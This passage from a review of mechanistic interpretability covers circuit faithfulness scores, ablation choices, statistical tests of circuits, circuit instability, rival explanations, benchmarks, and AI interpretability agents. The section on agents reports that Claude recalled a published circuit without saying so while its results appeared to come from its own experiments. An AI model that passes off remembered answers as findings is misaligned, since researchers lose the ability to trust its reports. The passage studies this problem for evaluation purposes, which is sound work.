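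*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) also reports faithfulness scores far from 100%. A circuit of features in Pythia-70M scored 3.48, where 1 is a perfect match, and two circuits in a Gemma model scored 0.07 and 0.23. Adding more features moved the scores towards 1, but not steadily.

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Their example is a tiny transformer that researchers had compiled from a program instead of training it, so they knew exactly how it worked. One connection carries only the positions of the tokens. It seems unnecessary when its activation is replaced with one from another text, which preserves the positions, but essential when its activation is set to zero, which erases them. An earlier study had tested three circuit-finding algorithms that replace activations, but marked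 them down for not matching the circuit defined by setting activations to zero. When graded against the circuit defined by replacement, all three algorithms found it perfectly.

For the sentence about Mary and John, averages preserve the information that the next word should be a name, so they suit the question of which name the model picks. A researcher who also wants to know why the model expects a name should use zeros. This reply justifies the 87% as an answer to the first question, but it doesn't explain why equally reasonable tests of that question disagree, or why the circuit does so badly on single sentences.

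### Statistical tests of circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, set three strict standards for a circuit:

- **Equivalence:** On a random example, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to get the higher score. The researchers accepted anything between 40% and 60%.
- **Independence:** When the circuit is missing, the scores of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
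- **Minimality:** Removing any connection should matter more than removing one that the researchers had added at random.

They applied these tests to two compiled models and to four circuits that other researchers had found in trained models. The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function, and the greater-than circuit completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

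| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled models | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that fail everything are the two from GPT-2 small. The others come from toy transformers.

A circuit that reproduced 99% of the model's logit difference on every sentence would fail the equivalence test, because the model would always score slightly higher. The minimality test, unlike that of Wang and colleagues, removes one connection from an otherwise intact circuit. A backup head that matters only when other heads are missing can therefore pass the older test and fail this one.

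Milder tests gave better results. The indirect-object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so chance doesn't explain its score. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the indirect-object circuit's connections, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, without making either much less faithful.

In both GPT-2 circuits, replacing the entire model's activations with those from a corrupted prompt hurt performance less than replacing only the circuit's activations. Replacing activations with zeros did not produce this pattern. A large drop in performance after ablating a circuit may therefore come partly from mixing activations from two prompts, not only from losing the circuit.

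A pass on the first two tests means only that the researchers found no significant difference or dependence. They didn't measure how often the tests would miss a real one, so the failures in the table are more informative than the passes.

### Whether the same circuit turns up again

Researchers usually find circuits with a sample of prompts, and another sample might give another circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied this in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using the indirect-object task, the greater-than task and subject-verb agreement. They drew 100 new datasets from each original by sampling with replacement, and ran the whole search again on each. In other experiments, they paraphrased the prompts, varied the strength of the noise or changed the settings of the search. To compare two circuits, they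 divided the number of connections in both by the number in either:

Jaccard index = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|

If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 80, the index is 80/120, or about 0.67.

The circuits varied a lot under nearly every kind of change. Even the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small differed considerably between sentences of the same type. Fast, approximate methods based on gradients added more noise, and the cutoff for including a connection in the circuit magnified these differences. If two connections have average effects of 0.101 and 0.099 and the cutoff is 0.1, a slightly different sample can reverse which one is included.

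*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares a method called CEAP with the usual gradient method, using four samples of 1,000 prompts drawn from a set of about 10,000, in models from GPT-2 small to Pythia-2.8B. The circuits CEAP found varied less from sample to sample and were about as faithful as those from the usual method. So some of the instability comes from the search method, and researchers can reduce it.

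The paper also found that different sentence templates activate different circuits, so it searched for a circuit separately in each template. This makes some of the earlier variation look less like error, because a model may handle two phrasings differently. However, a single circuit averaged over a mixture of templates, such as the fifteen Wang and colleagues used, may not describe any individual sentence very well.

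### Several explanations that pass the same tests

A larger sample can't show which of two incompatible explanations is right if both fit all possible data. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on.

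A network can compute this in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on. It could also check whether only the first is on or only the second is on, and output "true" if either holds. The two methods have different intermediate steps, so a claim that the network uses one conflicts with a claim that it uses the other.

The researchers tried two strategies. In the first, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that reproduced its behaviour, and then asked what those circuits computed. Many different circuits made no errors, and a single circuit allowed several consistent interpretations. In the second, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. They tested each match with activation patching, also called interchange interventions. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly,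 each in several places.

Several explanations of one thing are often compatible, for example because one is more detailed than another. Méloux and colleagues excluded such cases by fixing both the behaviour to explain and the kind of simplification. Their networks are tiny, and nobody can repeat the full search in a language model. But larger networks have far more candidate circuits, so there is no reason to expect the problem to go away by itself.

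They discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. On a pragmatic view, it only has to let people predict or control the model. An engineer who wants to know when GPT-2 small will confuse two names can use the account based on repetition, even if another set of heads would fit the tests equally well. Uniqueness matters more if the aim is to understand how the network works, and for that they suggest stricter criteria or requiring an explanation to pass several different kinds of test.

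The pragmatic view is reasonable, but it needs a stated purpose. An account of the indirect-object circuit that mentioned only the three name movers would predict many outputs correctly. It would not be enough for someone who wanted to remove the behaviour, because the backup heads would take over if the name movers were disabled.

Joshi and colleagues propose a middle position, in which researchers state the set of explanations they can't distinguish with their evidence. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Similarly, two circuits may give the same results under one kind of ablation and different results under another. Joshi and colleagues also argue that a method that is useful on current prompts isn't guaranteed to be useful on future ones unless one knows why it worked.

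### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Studies score circuits differently, so it is hard to tell which discovery method is best. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark with fixed prompts, fixed replacement prompts and a private test set. It covers indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, plus one that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit.

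The choice of models shows how narrow the classic example is. GPT-2 small scores 92% on indirect objects but only 6% on the multiple-choice questions and 0% on addition, so it has no successful behavior to explain on the last two tasks.

For circuits, the benchmark doesn't score a single circuit of a chosen size. It asks each method for circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections. With m for the logit difference, C for the circuit, N for the full model and ∅ for the model with everything ablated, the faithfulness of each is:

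f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

If the full model scores 4, the ablated model −2 and the circuit 2.5, then f = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. The benchmark summarises the ten values in two ways. The first is the area under the curve of f against size, which is larger for circuits that do the task well. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which is smaller for circuits that behave like the model. An f of 1.4 raises the first measure but counts as an error of 0.4 in the second. This matters for the negative name movers, because leaving them out of the circuit strengthens its preference for "Mary" but makes it a worse description of GPT-2.

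Under the formula given in the paper, circuits with more than half of the model's connections account for half of the area. Those circuits are far too large for anyone to understand, so a method could rank highly without finding good small circuits.

Methods based on attribution patching and methods that use gradient descent to learn which connections to keep were the best at finding circuits. A second part of the benchmark tests how well methods find a variable, such as the digit to carry in a sum, inside an activation. Distributed alignment search, which trains on examples of the variable, did best. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better than the plain entries of the activation vector. This is a serious result for feature-based explanations, but it only covers variables that the researcher has already named. People often use autoencoders to discover variables they hadn't thought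 of.

More recent work on circuit discovery has tried to apply what was learned in earlier searches to new behaviours. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a program to remove connections from GPT-2 small while keeping its behaviour intact. After training on twelve behaviours, the program found circuits for seven new ones without further training. These circuits had 480 to 1,175 connections, and a little more training made all of them smaller. Khadka acknowledges that a fresh search for each behaviour still finds smaller circuits with less computation.

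The study's checks are a good example for other studies to follow. Removing each circuit left almost none of the behaviour, and random circuits of the same size reproduced none of it. The circuits also contained 42 of the 44 components that earlier papers had named for six of the behaviours. This overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the whole model has only 158 nodes and a circuit with hundreds of connections will include many of them anyway.

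### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

An explanation may fit only the prompts used to find it. A harder test is to predict what the model will do with different prompts. Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict errors on sentences that repeated both names, and the model made those errors. But they note that someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit, and that the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis hadn't covered.

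*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition whose only task is this kind of prediction, applied to models that do well at olympiad mathematics. Given a problem that a model has solved, entrants have to predict whether the model will still be right when the problem changes in a specified way. The paper cites earlier attempts to identify generalisation from a model's circuits (Huang and colleagues, 2025) and from its attention patterns (Li and colleagues, 2025).

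Mathematicians generate the changes by turning each problem into a short program. For example, one problem gives the three sides of a triangle and asks for the length of a segment. The program solves it for any suitable side lengths, so the organisers can produce as many versions as they like with known answers. They label a model not robust on a problem if it fails most of the changed versions. They plan to test at least eight models on 180 problems, keeping 30 of the problems private for the final test.

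The organisers tried two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, in a test where guessing would be right half the time. A probe on the activations at the last token of the problem was right 58% of the time, with results varying by 7.5 percentage points, so it was only slightly better than guessing. A classifier based on the model's confidence during its reasoning was right 69% of the time, with results varying by 10 percentage points.

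A good score would show that something inside the model predicts failure, which is useful to anyone choosing between models, but it wouldn't show that the entrant had found the mechanism. Some problems may be fragile for every model, and a classifier could learn to recognise them from the text alone. The organisers say they are assuming that a model's outward behaviour on the original problem is insufficient in most cases. Interpretability methods will need to beat a method that sees only the text and the answers.

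### When a language model writes the explanation

An interpretability agent is a language model that designs and runs experiments on another model, then writes up what it finds. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes one based on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent received twenty prompts and the list of heads or MLPs in a published circuit. For each component, it proposed hypotheses, tested them with the logit lens, attention maps and activation patching, and revised them. Claude then grouped the components by their apparent roles. Across six circuits, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, or about fourteen per component.

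To score the agent, the researchers had GPT-5 match each description to one from the original human study. The agent's descriptions agreed fairly well with the published accounts, but so did those from a much simpler system in which Claude saw one fixed batch of results and answered at once. Either the extra experiments added little or the score couldn't detect what they added.

The researchers found several reasons to distrust the score. When they asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without giving it any data, it listed the groups, individual heads and their roles. Claude had never mentioned during the experiments that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions used different terms from the original paper, so a reader of the transcripts could easily have missed that it already knew the circuit. For another circuit, it didn't recall the published result but guessed something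 similar from the prompts.

To see whether Claude was using the experimental results, they then mixed random values into them. Accuracy fell clearly once more than about 70% of the mixture was random, so Claude can't have been relying on memory alone. With less noise, accuracy hardly changed. Claude may have been relying on memory in those cases, or it may still have been able to make out the pattern.

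The published answers can also be wrong. An earlier study labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When the researchers checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. A system that reproduced the label would have scored better than one that questioned it.

The researchers suggest an alternative test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model's output. They measured this for every pair of heads in a circuit, then scored each grouping from −1 to 1 by whether heads were more interchangeable within groups than between them. On the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, the published human grouping scored 0.21, the agent's groups 0.03 on average, the simpler system's −0.08 and random groups −0.28. This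 suggests that the human grouping reflects something real, and that the agent's is better than chance but much weaker. The test checks only whether a group's members belong together, so a group could score well even if its description is wrong.

### Questions to ask about someone else's explanation

- **What did the researchers put in place of the parts they removed?** The indirect-object circuit scored 87% with one choice, and over 100% or below 0% with others.
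- **Does the score hold for single prompts?** The same circuit matched GPT-2 small on average but not on many individual sentences.
- **Did anyone remove parts of the circuit from both the circuit and the model?** This exposed differences of up to 3.09 that the faithfulness score had hidden.
- **How well does a random circuit of the same size do, or a simpler one?** A thirteen-head circuit came closer to GPT-2's score than the 26-head one.
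- **Would new prompts give the same circuit?** Resampling often changed it, and different templates activated different circuits.
- **Which rival explanations did the tests rule out?** In a network of a few neurons, two incompatible algorithms both passed perfectly.
- **Does each label hold outside the original prompts?** A "previous-token head" attended most to the previous token in only 42% of ordinary cases.
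- **Could the explainer have known the answer already?** Claude could list the heads of the indirect-object circuit without running an experiment.
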